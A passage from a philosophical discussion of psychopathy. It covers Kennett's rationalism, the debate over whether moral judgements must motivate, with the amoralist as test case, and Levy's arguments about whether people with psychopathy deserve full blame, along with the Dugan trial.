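The "snakes in suits" are a problem for Kennett too. If an embezzler can plan ten years ahead and resist every impulse that might give him away, he responds well to reasons that concern himself. A Kantian can say that he ignores the reasons that other people's interests give him. The embezzler will answer that those aren't reasons for him, and his skill at planning is no evidence that he is wrong.

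### Must a moral judgement motivate?

Many philosophers think that moral judgements move people by their nature. On this view, called motivational internalism, anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has at least some motive not to do it. Externalists deny this, and think that the motive comes from something else, such as a desire to do what is right. (Williams's claim about internal reasons is different. It concerns what someone has reason to do, whatever he judges.)

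Externalists' favourite example is the amoralist, who sincerely judges an act such as robbery to be wrong but isn't moved at all by that judgment. People with psychopathy look like real amoralists, and if they are, internalism is false.

Internalists usually reply that these judgements aren't genuine. Sackris cites Michael Smith, who thinks psychopaths don't really make moral judgements; Jesse Prinz, who thinks they lack moral concepts or have very different ones; and Victor Kumar, who thinks they make only "proto" moral judgements. Smith compares the amoralist to a blind woman who has learned to name the colours of objects with a reliable machine. She gets the answers right, but it is at least debatable whether she fully understands what "red" means. Cleckley had already compared psychopathy to colour-blindness.

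But this reply risks becoming circular. If internalists' only reason for denying that a man has judged robbery to be wrong is that he isn't moved, nobody could ever find a counterexample. They need some other sign that his judgement isn't genuine. Philosophers often cited Blair's experiment because it seemed to supply one, but it has not held up well. Levy's account avoids this circularity because it predicts what psychopathic people will say about whether rules bind them, which researchers could test.

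The externalist's argument also has a gap. It requires people who are not moved at all by their moral judgments, and misconduct doesn't show that such people exist. As with Glaucon's ring, someone may break a rule because his scruples are weak rather than absent, so a researcher would have to offer him very small gains for breaking it and see whether he refused any. Many people with psychopathy are impulsive, which makes the test harder because they may have a weak moral motive that never changes what they do.

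Some internalists weaken their claim and say that moral judgements motivate people who are rational or psychologically normal. This allows for a deeply depressed woman who thinks she ought to visit her sick father but can't bring herself to care. It also allows for psychopathy, if that counts as abnormal. But the more conditions internalists add, the less their view bears on the amoralist, who may be calm, healthy and able to reason well.

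Psychopathy therefore doesn't clearly favor internalism or externalism. If the prudent rule-follower says that keeping the wallet is wrong and then keeps it without a qualm, an internalist will say that he doesn't really believe it, and an externalist will say that he believes it but isn't moved. Both agree that he has no moral motive to return it, so the dispute makes less difference to his case than one might expect.

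### Blame

It may be unfair to fully blame someone for hurting people if he can't grasp why it is wrong. Levy's first argument for this compares two thieves. An ordinary thief knows that his victim's distress is a moral reason not to rob her, but ignores it. A thief with psychopathy may know that she will be distressed without seeing her distress as a moral reason. Levy asks us to imagine a man with psychopathy in a slave-owning society that requires people to help hunt down runaways. We don't condemn him for not bothering to help, and Levy says that, from the man's own point of view, breaking the rule against robbery is no different.

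The second concerns plans. Levy thinks that killing or injuring a person is especially bad because it destroys or disrupts her projects. Understanding this requires the ability to imagine oneself in the past and future, and many people with psychopathy seem to be bad at that. One said that a man he had murdered had "learned a hard lesson about life". Levy argues that if he doesn't understand what it is to have a life that stretches over time, he can't in the full sense intend to take someone's life.

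A critic can reply that indifference is what we blame people for. The robber knows that the old woman is frightened and will miss her money, and he treats this as unimportant. His failure to see it as a moral reason looks like part of the offence. This reply seems persuasive when the person could have noticed the reason and didn't bother, but less so for someone whose brain made him unable to notice it, if such people exist.

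Levy's excuses would not help the clever sociopath very much. Levy admits that higher-functioning psychopaths may have less trouble imagining the future, and so may deserve more blame. The clever sociopath plans better than most of us and knows exactly what his victims stand to lose. His only remaining excuse is that he doesn't see their distress as a moral reason, and Levy's critics will think this makes him worse.

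Courts have heard similar arguments. In 2009 lawyers for Brian Dugan, who faced execution in Illinois, called the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl to testify that Dugan had psychopathy and that emotion might not inform his choices as it does other people's. The jury sentenced Dugan to death anyway. Sackris thinks courts should be very sceptical of such defences until there is much better evidence about how people with psychopathy make judgements.

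Palo Alto University warns that the diagnosis can also lead to more restrictive sentences, which assessors may justify by assuming that a person with a high checklist score lacks empathy. It adds that these scores are at best moderately correlated with later offending, and that many reviews have found that people with psychopathy benefit from rehabilitation about as much as other offenders.
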